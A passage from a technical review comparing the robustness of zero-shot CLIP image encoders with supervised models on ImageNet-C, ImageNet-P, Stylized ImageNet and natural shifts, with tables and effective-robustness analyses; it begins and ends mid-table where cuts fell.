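| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 76.1% | 35.1% | 22.2% | 39.2% |
| | CLIP | 59.9% | 60.5% | 35.5% | 26.7% |
| ResNet-101 | Supervised | 77.4% | 37.7% | 25.2% | 44.1% |
| | CLIP | 62.3% | 68.0% | 41.1% | 32.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | Supervised | 78.7% | 44.7% | 32.6% | 50.8% |
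| | CLIP | 63.4% | 69.3% | 42.4% | 40.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | Supervised | 84.2% | 50.9% | 38.1% | 60.1% |
| | CLIP | 68.4% | 77.8% | 48.5% | 43.9% |

In every pair, CLIP is 15 or 16 points less accurate than the supervised model on clean images. It is more accurate on renditions and sketches, but less accurate on corruptions, by 12.5 points for ResNet-50, 12.0 for ResNet-101, 10.5 for ViT-B/32 and 16.3 for ViT-B/16.

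The contrast is less sharp on the other natural shifts. In Wang and colleagues' figures, CLIP's ResNets are more accurate than their counterparts on all of these shifts except ImageNet-V2. They say the same of CLIP in general, but its ViT-B/32 is less accurate than the supervised ViT-B/32 on five of the seven natural sets, and its ViT-B/16 is less accurate than the supervised ViT-B/16 on four. Averaged over all seven, CLIP leads by 9.4 points for ResNet-50 and 13.3 for ResNet-101, but by only 1.5 for ViT-B/32 and 3.5 for ViT-B/16.

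Among the transformers, then, CLIP has a large lead in plain accuracy only on pictures in a different style. Corruptions are still a clear weakness. Both CLIP transformers trail by more than 10 points on ImageNet-C, while neither trails by more than 4 points on any natural shift except ImageNet-V2.

How robust CLIP appears on ImageNet-C depends heavily on which supervised model it is compared with. CLIP's ViT-B/32 scores slightly higher than the supervised ResNet-50 (40.3% against 39.2%), although it is almost 13 points worse on clean images. The supervised ViT-B/32 scores 50.8%, so much of CLIP's apparent protection against corruptions comes from the transformer. A study that compared CLIP's ViT-B/32 only with the ResNet-50 would probably attribute that protection to image-text training. Architecture also matters within CLIP. Its ResNet-101 and ViT-B/32 learned from the same 400 million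 image-text pairs and differ by only 1 point on clean images, yet the ViT-B/32 is 8 points more accurate on ImageNet-C. The much larger ResNet50x16 is the most accurate of the six on clean images, at 70.7%, but scores 41.4% on ImageNet-C, less than the ViT-B/16.

Two clean accuracies differ between the paper's tables. CLIP's ViT-B/16 scores 66.94% in the table of natural shifts and 68.43% in the table of corruptions, and the supervised ResNet-101 scores 76.20% and 77.37%. The ResNet-101 figures for the five image-based natural shifts are identical to those that Radford and colleagues published, so they may come from that paper, and the corruption figures may come from a new run. The 1.5-point difference for the ViT-B/16 changes whether CLIP's deficit is larger on ImageNet-C or on clean images. The deficit is 16.3 points on ImageNet-C, compared with 15.8 on clean images using the higher figure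 or 17.3 using the lower one. The comparisons below use the clean accuracies from the corruption table.

### Large deficits on JPEG compression and small ones on fog

The gap between the supervised model and CLIP varies widely across the 15 corruptions. The next table gives the supervised model's accuracy minus CLIP's, in percentage points, calculated from the accuracies Wang and colleagues report for each type. A negative number means CLIP did better.

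| Corruption | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 16.3 | 15.1 | 15.3 | 15.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 9.7 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 14.6 |
| Shot noise | 8.9 | 9.3 | 6.0 | 14.9 |
| Impulse noise | 11.6 | 10.0 | 7.7 | 17.1 |
| Defocus blur | 12.7 | 13.1 | 8.3 | 12.3 |
| Frosted glass | 12.0 | 13.8 | 16.6 | 18.2 |
| Motion blur | 13.3 | 14.2 | 13.3 | 18.1 |
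| Zoom blur | 12.6 | 13.9 | 11.1 | 18.6 |
| Snow | 9.9 | 8.2 | −2.8 | 17.0 |
| Frost | 11.2 | 10.2 | 1.9 | 16.3 |
| Fog | 7.3 | 5.8 | 10.3 | 10.0 |
| Brightness | 17.7 | 15.3 | 10.2 | 15.9 |
| Contrast | 6.2 | 4.0 | 14.5 | 7.8 |
| Elastic distortion | 17.0 | 18.4 | 16.5 | 21.9 |
| Pixelation | 16.7 | 14.6 | 19.3 | 21.7 |
| JPEG compression | 21.0 | 19.8 | 17.5 | 19.6 |

CLIP trails the supervised models by more under JPEG compression and elastic distortion than on clean images in all four pairs, and the same is true of pixelation in three. These corruptions disturb fine detail but leave the overall layout intact. Fog and reduced contrast weaken the whole picture but mostly preserve its edges, and CLIP's deficit on them is small in most pairs. This may be because CLIP depends more on fine detail than the supervised models do, but these accuracies are not enough to establish that.

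On severe corruptions, the gap in percentage points can understate how far CLIP falls behind a supervised model, because both accuracies are low. On impulse noise, the supervised ResNet-50 scores 23.8% and CLIP's ResNet-50 scores 12.2%. This 11.6-point gap is smaller than the gap on clean images, but CLIP classifies only about half as many images correctly as the supervised model, compared with 79% as many on clean images.

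For ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16, fog and contrast are the only corruptions on which CLIP does better relative to its counterpart, by this ratio, than on clean images. For ViT-B/32, CLIP's ratio improves on eight corruptions, including all three kinds of noise, but gets worse on contrast.

CLIP's only outright win, on snow, also comes from the ViT-B/32 pair, where CLIP scores 34.3% and the supervised model scores 31.5%. The supervised ViT-B/32 does worse on snow than the supervised ResNet-50, while the supervised ViT-B/16 scores 60.5%. CLIP's ViT-B/32 scores between CLIP's ResNet-101 and its ViT-B/16, as expected. The win is therefore more likely due to a weak supervised baseline than to a particular strength of CLIP.

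The noise results are another reason not to rely on one pair. CLIP's deficit on noise is about half its deficit on clean images for ViT-B/32 and roughly equal to it for ViT-B/16, although the two CLIP models share their training data and differ mainly in patch size. These figures compare the models' accuracy on corrupted images and do not measure effective robustness.

### Flip rates, painted textures and learned prompts

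ImageNet-P, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced together with ImageNet-C, tests stability instead of accuracy. It consists of short sequences of slightly altered versions of one picture, for example as the picture gradually brightens or rotates. The flip probability FP is the share of steps at which the model's top prediction changes. As with mCE, the score divides by AlexNet's result and averages over the types of change, of which there are ten:

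$$\mathrm{mFR}^f = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{p=1}^{10}\frac{\mathrm{FP}^f_p}{\mathrm{FP}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_p}$$

This is the mean flip rate, which papers report on the same scale as mCE, with AlexNet at 100.

Stylized ImageNet returns to accuracy. It replaces the texture of each photograph with the style of a painting, so a model has to recognise the object mainly by its shape. Wang and colleagues obtained these results:

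| Image encoder | Flip rate, supervised | Flip rate, CLIP | Stylized ImageNet, supervised | Stylized ImageNet, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 57.9 | 113.7 | 20.2% | 12.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 53.0 | 98.9 | 24.3% | 17.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 35.3 | 74.5 | 30.6% | 17.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2 | 64.9 | 36.4% | 25.8% |

CLIP's predictions flip about twice as often as those of its counterparts, and CLIP's ResNet-50 is less stable than AlexNet. The gap shrinks but remains when the score counts changes in the top five classes instead of only the top one.

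Part of the instability may come from CLIP's lower overall accuracy. A flip counts even if both predictions are wrong, so a model that gives two similar classes nearly equal scores on the clean image can flip between them after a very small change. AlexNet's clean accuracy is about 57%, close to the 59.9% of CLIP's ResNet-50, and the two have similar flip rates. The flip rates are therefore weaker evidence about corruptions than they seem, though they matter for uses such as video, where an unstable label is itself a problem.

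The Stylized ImageNet results help clarify the scope of CLIP's success on ImageNet-R. Both datasets change the style of images and include painting styles, yet CLIP's ViT-B/32 is 25 points ahead of its counterpart on ImageNet-R and 13 points behind it on Stylized ImageNet. In ImageNet-R, a person drew, painted or made the object and usually kept its identifying features. In Stylized ImageNet, an algorithm applies a painting's texture to a photograph, which produces pictures that few people would make or caption. CLIP's gain therefore seems to apply to styles in which people depict things, not to texture changes in general. Wang and colleagues likewise suspect that CLIP does badly on synthetic images because its pretraining data lacks them.

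They also tested whether better prompts would help. Their method, CLIP-Auto, starts from the words "A photo of a" and repeatedly swaps one word or word fragment for the candidate that most reduces the classification loss on ImageNet's training images. It then combines 7 to 186 of the resulting prompts, depending on the encoder. Clean accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.9 points. Accuracy on ImageNet-C changed by between −0.5 and +0.8 points, and the results on Stylized ImageNet and ImageNet-P barely changed.

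Wang and colleagues conclude that the image encoder determines robustness and that prompts have little influence on it. This is plausible because corrupting a picture changes only the image embedding. But the prompt search used clean pictures, so prompts optimised on corrupted pictures could have more influence. CLIP-Auto also learns from ImageNet's labels, so it is not quite zero-shot.

### A more favourable result on 17 distortions

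An earlier paper, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), was much more favourable to CLIP. It compared 52 models with people on 17 sets of altered images. Twelve of the sets each test one change, either at several strengths (such as uniform noise, blur, low contrast or rotation) or by comparing normal pictures with altered ones (such as greyscale copies). The other five are sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, stylised images and "cue conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

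Ninety people completed 85,120 trials in a darkened laboratory. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a masking pattern, and the person chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, chair or airplane. The short exposure makes for a fairer comparison with networks that process an image in a single pass, but people might do better with more time.

CLIP with a ViT-B/32 encoder averaged 70.8%, third among the 52 models and close to human accuracy:

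| Model | Average accuracy on the 17 sets |
|---|---|
| Noisy Student (300 million extra images) | 82.9% |
| Supervised ViT-L, pretrained on 14 million images | 73.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 70.8% |
| Supervised ViT-B, pretrained on 14 million images | 66.9% |
| Supervised ViT-B | 65.8% |
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 55.9% |

CLIP's errors also matched human errors more closely than any other model's did. Geirhos and colleagues measured this with error consistency, which is how often a model and a person get the same images right or wrong, corrected for the agreement expected from their accuracies alone. A score of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. CLIP scored 0.28, the ResNet-50 scored 0.21, and Noisy Student scored 0.17 despite its higher accuracy.

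CLIP's ViT-B/32 is thus about 5 points ahead of a supervised ViT-B here, while in RoZ it is 10.5 points behind a supervised ViT-B/32 on ImageNet-C. The supervised models are not identical, but the design of the tests probably explains much of the difference, starting with the number of classes. Geirhos and colleagues converted a model's 1,000 class probabilities into 16 by averaging the probabilities of the ImageNet classes that belong to each category. If category K contains $n_K$ ImageNet classes and $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability of class c for image x, the model chooses the category with the highest

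$$\frac{1}{n_K}\sum_{c\in K}p(c\mid x)$$

A model that mistakes a blurred Labrador for a golden retriever makes an error on ImageNet-C, but it can still be correct on the 16-category test, where both are "dog". All models benefit from this, especially those that mostly confuse similar classes. CLIP starts 15 points behind on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If fine distinctions such as dog breeds cause much of that deficit, the 16-category test would remove that part of it even on undistorted images. The 16 categories also cover only 227 of the 1,000 classes. Scoring RoZ's ImageNet-C predictions by category would show how much the choice of categories matters, but neither study did so.

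The choice of images also favours CLIP. The 17 sets include sketches from ImageNet-Sketch, where CLIP has a large advantage, but not JPEG compression or pixelation, where it has some of its largest deficits. Geirhos and colleagues also left out conditions in which people scored below 20%, such as the strongest noise and blur and the lowest contrast. ImageNet-C has no such limit and gives its highest severities the same weight as its lowest.

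Familiarity with some of the changes may also have helped. Geirhos and colleagues thought it likely that CLIP's training had included more greyscale and low-contrast pictures than ImageNet training does. That fits CLIP's small deficits on contrast in three of the four RoZ pairs. It fits less well with the deficits on JPEG compression, which are among the largest even though JPEG images are common on the web.

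The two studies agree on architecture. Geirhos and colleagues found that CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder did poorly on nearly everything except high-pass images, which keep only fine detail. They also tested whether CLIP benefits from better labels than ImageNet's, about 6% of which are wrong. They had CLIP relabel all of ImageNet, then trained one new ResNet-50 on CLIP's top choice for each image and another on its full set of probabilities. Neither was more robust than an ordinary ResNet-50. They concluded that neither the image-text loss nor the transformer alone explains CLIP's results, and that the two work better together.

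Their SimCLR results bear on whether training without text can prepare a model better for corruptions. SimCLR models did unusually well on uniform noise, low contrast and high-pass images. Supervised models trained with the same image alterations did just as well, so the benefit came from the alterations, not from how SimCLR learns. CLIP was trained without these alterations, which may be one reason its ResNets do badly.

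### Scores of newer encoders

The encoders in both studies date from 2021, and later ones are far more accurate. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta image encoder with 1.9 billion parameters, trained on 5.4 billion image-text pairs and then on 22 million captioned videos. Its zero-shot accuracy is 85.4% on ImageNet, 96.5% on ImageNet-R and 92.6% on ImageNet-A. The largest version of Google's SigLIP 2 scores 85.0%, 96.6% and 90.5% on the same datasets. Both are more accurate than the supervised ViT-B/16 in RoZ even on clean images, so they do not have the deficit relative to that model that accounted for much of CLIP's poor performance on ImageNet-C.

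Papers on these encoders give little information about zero-shot performance on corruptions, and "robustness" in this literature has largely come to mean robustness to natural shifts. Bolya and colleagues report an average "robustness" of 86.6% over six test sets, none of which is a corruption benchmark: ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and the ordinary ImageNet validation set. The main zero-shot comparison in *SigLIP 2* (2025) also omits ImageNet-C.

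*DINOv3* (2025) is the best recent source of ImageNet-C scores. It introduced an encoder that learns from images without text, and it compares this encoder with competing encoders using linear probes (linear classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels), so the results are not zero-shot.

| Encoder | Trained with text | Clean | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | mCE on ImageNet-C (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
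| DINOv3 | No | 88.4% | 91.1% | 79.0% | 19.6 |
| Perception Encoder | Yes | 89.3% | 92.2% | 80.2% | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | No | 87.3% | 81.1% | 66.4% | 24.1 |
| AIMv2 | Yes | 87.9% | 82.3% | 69.0% | 29.5 |
| SigLIP 2 | Yes | 89.1% | 92.2% | 78.6% | 30.0 |
| Web-DINO | No | 85.9% | 75.6% | 69.7% | 31.2 |
| EVA-CLIP (18 billion parameters) | Yes | 87.9% | 85.2% | 71.9% | 33.0 |
| Franca | No | 84.8% | 67.6% | 54.5% | 40.0 |

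For the 2021 ViT-B/16 models, normalizing the RoZ figures by AlexNet's published errors gives an mCE of about 72 for CLIP and 50 for the supervised model. The newer encoders' scores of 20 to 33 are much better than both. But these encoders are many times larger, take images of 448 or 512 pixels a side, and use classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, so the improvement cannot be attributed to better image-text training alone.

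Performance on natural shifts poorly predicts how the models rank on mCE (last column). DINOv2 is 11 points behind SigLIP 2 on ImageNet-R and 12 behind on ObjectNet, but its mCE is 6 points better. Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 are almost equal on clean images and equal on ImageNet-R, yet their mCE differs by 7 points. Both are CLIP-family models that learn from text, so the difference must come from something more specific.

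Altering images during training may partly explain the differences in corruption robustness. Bolya and colleagues trained with random changes of brightness and saturation, heavy cropping, flipping, and a loss term that makes the encoder produce similar features when parts of the picture are hidden. DINO models learn by matching differently altered copies of the same image, much as SimCLR does. Training without text is not enough for robustness, since Franca was trained that way and has the worst mCE in the table.

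These probe results may not carry over to zero-shot use. Fitting a classifier to ImageNet labels raises Perception Encoder's accuracy from 85.4% to 89.3% on ImageNet and from 80.2% to 81.6% on ImageNet-V2, but lowers it from 96.5% to 92.2% on ImageNet-R and from 76.5% to 71.9% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP's accuracy changed in the same way. Accuracy on corrupted images could rise or fall, but ImageNet-C contains ImageNet's own photographs, which suggests a rise like that on ImageNet-V2. The DINOv3 team has also trained a text encoder to match a smaller DINOv3 model, which allows zero-shot classification, but the published results for that task cover ImageNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, not ImageNet-C.

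*On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests zero-shot models on corruptions but includes no supervised models for comparison. It covers CLIP, the original SigLIP and ALIGN, a similar encoder, in six practical domains, each with corruptions chosen to suit it. CLIP had the lowest mCE in every domain, although in some SigLIP lost less accuracy relative to its clean performance. In a test of recognising people, ALIGN was the most accurate of the three on clean images, but its accuracy fell almost to chance under slight noise, while CLIP and SigLIP remained robust. Encoders that learn from image-text pairs can differ greatly on corruptions, and one cannot tell from their clean accuracy which will fail.

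## Comparisons that adjust for clean accuracy, pretraining and augmentation

In the RoZ benchmark, CLIP trails its supervised counterparts on ImageNet-C by about as much as it trails them on clean images, so it is unclear from the raw scores whether CLIP is unusually sensitive to corruption or just a weaker ImageNet classifier. Different ways of adjusting for clean accuracy give opposite answers. CLIP retains a smaller share of its clean accuracy under corruption than its counterparts do, but it scores higher on corrupted images than most supervised models with similar clean accuracy.

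The simplest adjustment is retention. The scores that Wang and colleagues published give these values:

| Image encoder | Supervised | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.515 | 0.446 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.570 | 0.515 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.645 | 0.636 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.714 | 0.641 |

CLIP has lower retention in all four pairs, though the difference is small for ViT-B/32. But retention also tends to be lower for less accurate supervised models. Among the ImageNet models that Taori and colleagues tested, AlexNet retains 38% of its accuracy and ResNet-50 retains 55%. CLIP's ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 59.9%, so a fairer baseline is a supervised model with a clean accuracy of about 60%.

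### A trend from weaker supervised models

Taori and colleagues' collection includes twelve standard models with clean accuracies between 55% and 70%:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy under corruption |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 21.6% |
| SqueezeNet 1.0 | 58.1% | 20.2% |
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 58.2% | 20.2% |
| ShuffleNet, half width | 60.6% | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50, semi-supervised (rotation) | 60.9% | 26.4% |
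| ResNet-50, semi-supervised (exemplar) | 61.6% | 33.9% |
| MNASNet, half width | 67.6% | 27.9% |
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | 28.6% |
| ShuffleNet | 69.4% | 30.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 35.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 38.8% |
| VGG-13 | 69.9% | 28.5% |

Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible changes in relative corruption robustness between AlexNet and the ResNets, which supports using one trend for different architectures. That trend is rough, however, since GoogLeNet and VGG-13 in the table have almost the same clean accuracy but differ by 10 points under corruption.

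A straight line fitted to the twelve models on the logit scale is

$$\mathrm{logit}(\text{corruption accuracy}) = 0.99\,\mathrm{logit}(\text{clean accuracy}) - 1.55$$

The slope is almost exactly 1, so corruptions divide these models' odds of a correct answer by a roughly constant factor of 4.7. A line through all the standard models in the collection, including much stronger ones, is steeper (slope 1.41, intercept −1.85). The next table compares CLIP's scores with both lines.

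| CLIP encoder | Clean | ImageNet-C | Predicted from the twelve models | Effective robustness, twelve models | Effective robustness, all standard models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.9% | 26.7% | 23.9% | +2.8 | +5.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 62.3% | 32.1% | 25.8% | +6.2 | +7.9 |
| ResNet50x4 | 66.3% | 34.4% | 29.2% | +5.2 | +5.5 |
| ResNet50x16 | 70.7% | 41.4% | 33.6% | +7.8 | +6.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | 63.4% | 40.3% | 26.7% | +13.6 | +14.9 |
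| ViT-B/16 | 68.4% | 43.9% | 31.3% | +12.6 | +12.0 |

All six CLIP encoders lie above both lines, but the result is convincing only for the two transformers. The twelve supervised models range from 4.3 points below their own line to 8.6 points above it, and CLIP's four ResNets fall within that range. CLIP's ResNet-50 also has two close matches in the first table, the semi-supervised ResNet-50s, which learned from ImageNet images with only some of the labels. They score 26.4% and 33.9% under corruption, and CLIP's ResNet-50 scores 26.7%, so it is best described as on the trend.

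The two sources average over different corruptions. Taori and colleagues used 38 settings, which include extra corruption types and count stored and freshly generated versions separately, while Wang and colleagues used the standard 15 types. The supervised ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, which appear in both sources, score 2.4 and 2.0 points higher on the 38 settings. The lines therefore probably predict slightly too high an accuracy on ImageNet-C, and CLIP's effective robustness is probably a point or two higher than the table shows.

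Wang and colleagues describe CLIP's effective robustness outside the natural shifts as "comparable" to that of standard models and its relative robustness as considerably lower. For ImageNet-C, "comparable" fits the ResNets but understates the transformers' effective robustness.

Even the transformers' scores are unexceptional compared with those of models trained for robustness. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized ImageNet scores 60.2% on clean images and 39.4% on corrupted ones, and one trained with strong Gaussian noise scores 64.2% and 39.8%. CLIP's ViT-B/32 achieves similar scores of 63.4% and 40.3% without any such training, but it also has a newer architecture.

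### Two explanations for CLIP's low clean accuracy

The logit trend and retention give different results because they rest on different assumptions about why CLIP is less accurate on clean images. The logit trend is based on the assumption that CLIP is a weaker classifier and that every image is somewhat harder for it. Such a model classifies many clean images correctly by only a small margin, and corruption turns these into errors.

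Zero-shot classifiers can also make errors unrelated to image quality. ImageNet has separate classes for crane the bird and crane the machine, and a prompt containing only the word "crane" does not distinguish them. Errors caused by class names occur on both clean and corrupted images. If they remove the same share of correct answers from both, retention stays the same and effective robustness rises, as it does with random guessing.

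Each explanation predicts how CLIP should score if its encoder were exactly as resistant to corruption as its supervised counterpart:

| Image encoder | Prediction with equal retention | Prediction with equal loss of odds | CLIP's actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 30.8% | 23.1% | 26.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 35.5% | 27.6% | 32.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | 40.9% | 32.6% | 40.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 48.9% | 38.0% | 43.9% |

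CLIP always falls between the two predictions. The ViT-B/32 figures especially weaken the claim that CLIP resists corruption. If a random fifth of the supervised ViT-B/32's correct answers became wrong, it would score 63.0% on clean images and 40.6% on ImageNet-C, almost the same as CLIP. The 13.6 points of effective robustness could therefore arise without any extra resistance to noise or blur.

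CLIP's clean errors probably come from both sources, so it is unclear whether CLIP has an underlying advantage or disadvantage on corruptions. There is no similar uncertainty on ImageNet-R, where CLIP leads by 24.6 to 30.3 points before any adjustment.

### Effective robustness with several in-distribution test sets

A related objection applies to effective robustness on natural shifts, which uses ImageNet accuracy to measure a model's ordinary ability even though ImageNet is the training distribution only for the supervised models. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that this choice can determine the outcome of the comparison.

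One study compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of Flickr images, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test set. When clean accuracy was measured on ImageNet, most of the YFCC models had higher ImageNet-V2 accuracy than the ImageNet models' trend predicted, so they looked more robust. The result reversed when clean accuracy was measured on held-out YFCC images, with most of the ImageNet models above the YFCC models' trend. Each group looked robust when the clean test images came from the other group's data source, because its clean accuracy was then low.

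Shi and colleagues proposed using both reference tests at once. Let $\mathrm{acc}_1$ be a model's accuracy on ImageNet and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ its accuracy on held-out images from the web dataset. The trend line becomes a plane:

$$\mathrm{logit}(\beta(x,y)) = w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b$$

Effective robustness is then the accuracy on the shifted set minus $\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1, \mathrm{acc}_2)$. Web datasets have captions instead of class labels, so Shi and colleagues labelled the images automatically by matching captions to ImageNet class names. They fitted the plane to models trained on ImageNet, on the web dataset, and on mixtures of the two.

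The comparison with LAION includes 107 models. The first two columns of results below show how much of the variation in accuracy under distribution shift each method explains (R², where 1 is a perfect fit). The last two show the average effective robustness of the models trained only on LAION.

| Shifted set | R², ImageNet only | R², both tests | Effective robustness, ImageNet only | Effective robustness, both tests |
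|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | +9.5 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | +8.7 | −1.1 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | +4.2 | +1.8 |

The advantage of the LAION models almost vanishes. This is partly expected because those models were used to fit the plane, so Shi and colleagues also tested downloaded models that were not used in the fit. For OpenCLIP models, an open reproduction of CLIP trained here on LAION, effective robustness fell from 39.8 to 7.5 points on ImageNet-R and from 38.9 to −1.3 on ImageNet-Sketch. The plane therefore predicts the performance of new models well, although some advantage on ImageNet-R remains.

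Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no better effective robustness than standard classifiers once accuracy on LAION images is also adjusted for. If LAION contains many drawings and product pictures, however, accuracy on its images partly measures the ability to recognise renditions, and adjusting for it removes the skill that ImageNet-R tests. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that test sets such as ImageNet-R may be less of a shift for web-trained models. Their result explains CLIP's gains as familiarity with a different range of images, which is close to what Fang and colleagues concluded, but CLIP is still more accurate on renditions.

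Shi and colleagues tested the method only on natural shifts, so it has not settled the question for corruptions, and they cautioned that accuracy on some corruptions does not follow a linear trend. The method also requires known training data, which rules out OpenAI's CLIP models. But the same bias probably affects the ImageNet-C estimates above. ImageNet accuracy probably understates a web-trained encoder's general ability, so a second reference test would probably raise the predicted scores and reduce the transformers' 12 to 15 points of effective robustness.

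### CLIP models between zero-shot and fine-tuned

Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, in *Models Out Of Line*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, studied natural shifts and corruptions together. They compared 28 standard ImageNet models, five models from a leaderboard for ImageNet-C, and 33 CLIP models. The CLIP models came from three Vision Transformers: ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/14. For each, the researchers blended the weights of the zero-shot model with those of a version fine-tuned on ImageNet:

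$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{zero-shot}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

At α = 0 the model is zero-shot, and at α = 1 it is fully fine-tuned. At most three of the 33 models are therefore purely zero-shot, and the published correlations pool all 33.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues asked which properties of a model predict its accuracy under shift. They tested clean accuracy and the model's sensitivity to changes in an image's Fourier amplitudes. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Phases carry most of the information about edges and structure, so people can usually still recognise an image after its amplitudes change.

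The test takes two random validation images and moves the amplitudes of one towards those of the other in 100 steps, while its phases stay fixed. The model classifies every image along the path. The researchers then measure how much of the variation in its class probabilities consists of rapid fluctuations. A low value means that the predictions change smoothly. The table gives the share of variation in shifted accuracy (R²) that each property explains:

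| Test set | Clean accuracy, CLIP | Clean accuracy, other models | Amplitude sensitivity, CLIP | Amplitude sensitivity, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| Reduced contrast | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| Defocus blur | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.14 |

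The CLIP models with smoother predictions tend to be more accurate on renditions, sketches and all three corruptions, which suggests that one property could contribute to both kinds of robustness. As Fridovich-Keil and colleagues stress, the evidence that smoothness causes robustness is weak. The 33 models come from only three encoders, and many properties change together as an encoder grows or its weights move towards the fine-tuned version. The same measure explains almost nothing about the other models, although a related one, the number of steps before the top prediction changes, works well for them on corruptions.

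The slopes of the fitted lines bear more directly on the choice of baseline. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues fitted the lines on the probit scale, which closely resembles the logit scale. For the non-CLIP models, the slope of corruption accuracy against clean accuracy was 1.28 for contrast, 1.39 for defocus blur and 1.73 for Gaussian noise, compared with 0.80 to 0.86 for the CLIP models. The steep slopes for the non-CLIP models mean that a supervised model with CLIP's modest clean accuracy would do very badly on noise. They support using the steeper of the two trend lines above, which gives a higher estimate of CLIP's effective robustness.

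The paper describes the CLIP models as having far higher effective robustness than the five leaderboard models, most of which used data augmentation to improve their performance on corruptions. It makes this judgement about natural shifts and corruptions together, so CLIP's advantage may not be equal on both.

### Architecture and individual corruptions

CLIP's ViT-B/32 slightly outscores the supervised ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, but the two models differ in both architecture and training. The four matched pairs in RoZ can be used to roughly separate the effects of architecture and training. For each pair, the table lists the supervised model first and then CLIP, and gives the factor by which corruption divides each model's odds of a correct answer, so a smaller factor means less damage.

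| Corruption | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | 5.0 → 4.1 | 4.3 → 3.5 | 3.6 → 2.6 | 3.5 → 2.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 7.7 → 6.1 | 6.4 → 5.0 | 4.7 → 2.9 | 4.5 → 3.3 |
| Motion blur | 5.1 → 4.4 | 4.3 → 3.8 | 3.1 → 2.5 | 3.2 → 2.7 |
| Fog | 3.8 → 2.4 | 3.5 → 2.2 | 2.8 → 2.0 | 3.3 → 2.0 |
| Contrast | 5.0 → 3.0 | 4.5 → 2.6 | 2.5 → 2.1 | 4.2 → 2.4 |
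| Elastic distortion | 3.9 → 3.8 | 3.4 → 3.6 | 2.7 → 2.5 | 3.1 → 3.1 |
| Pixelation | 3.9 → 3.8 | 3.0 → 2.6 | 1.9 → 1.9 | 2.1 → 2.2 |
| JPEG compression | 2.8 → 3.1 | 2.3 → 2.5 | 2.1 → 2.0 | 2.3 → 2.2 |

On the 15-type average, the factor falls from 5.0 for the supervised ResNet-50 to 2.6 for CLIP's ViT-B/32. Changing only the architecture brings it to 3.6, and changing only the training brings it to 4.1. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 49% to 71% of the improvement, depending on which change is made first. With the steeper trend line, the transformer accounts for only 29% to 45%, and CLIP's training accounts for the rest. Both changes matter, but the data are too sparse to divide the improvement more exactly.

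Results for individual corruptions are more informative than the average. In every pair, CLIP loses less than its counterpart on Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and contrast. It has little or no advantage on elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression, even by this comparatively favourable measure. If errors over class names explained the whole pattern, they should help CLIP on these corruptions too. The encoders therefore seem likely to differ in which corruptions they can withstand.

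### Labelled pretraining and augmentation

The supervised transformers in the RoZ pairs may also have had more than standard ImageNet training. Some supervised transformers are pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger labelled dataset with about 21,000 classes, and many use a training recipe called AugReg. AugReg randomly alters the training images (data augmentation) and discourages the network from fitting its training data too closely (regularisation).

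*Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for ViT-B/16 models that show these influences. All the models finished their training on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet, so the two that began as CLIP models are no longer zero-shot classifiers. The last column gives effective robustness on ImageNet-C, calculated from the line through all the standard models in Taori and colleagues' collection.

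| Pretraining | Clean | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-C | Effective robustness, ImageNet-C |
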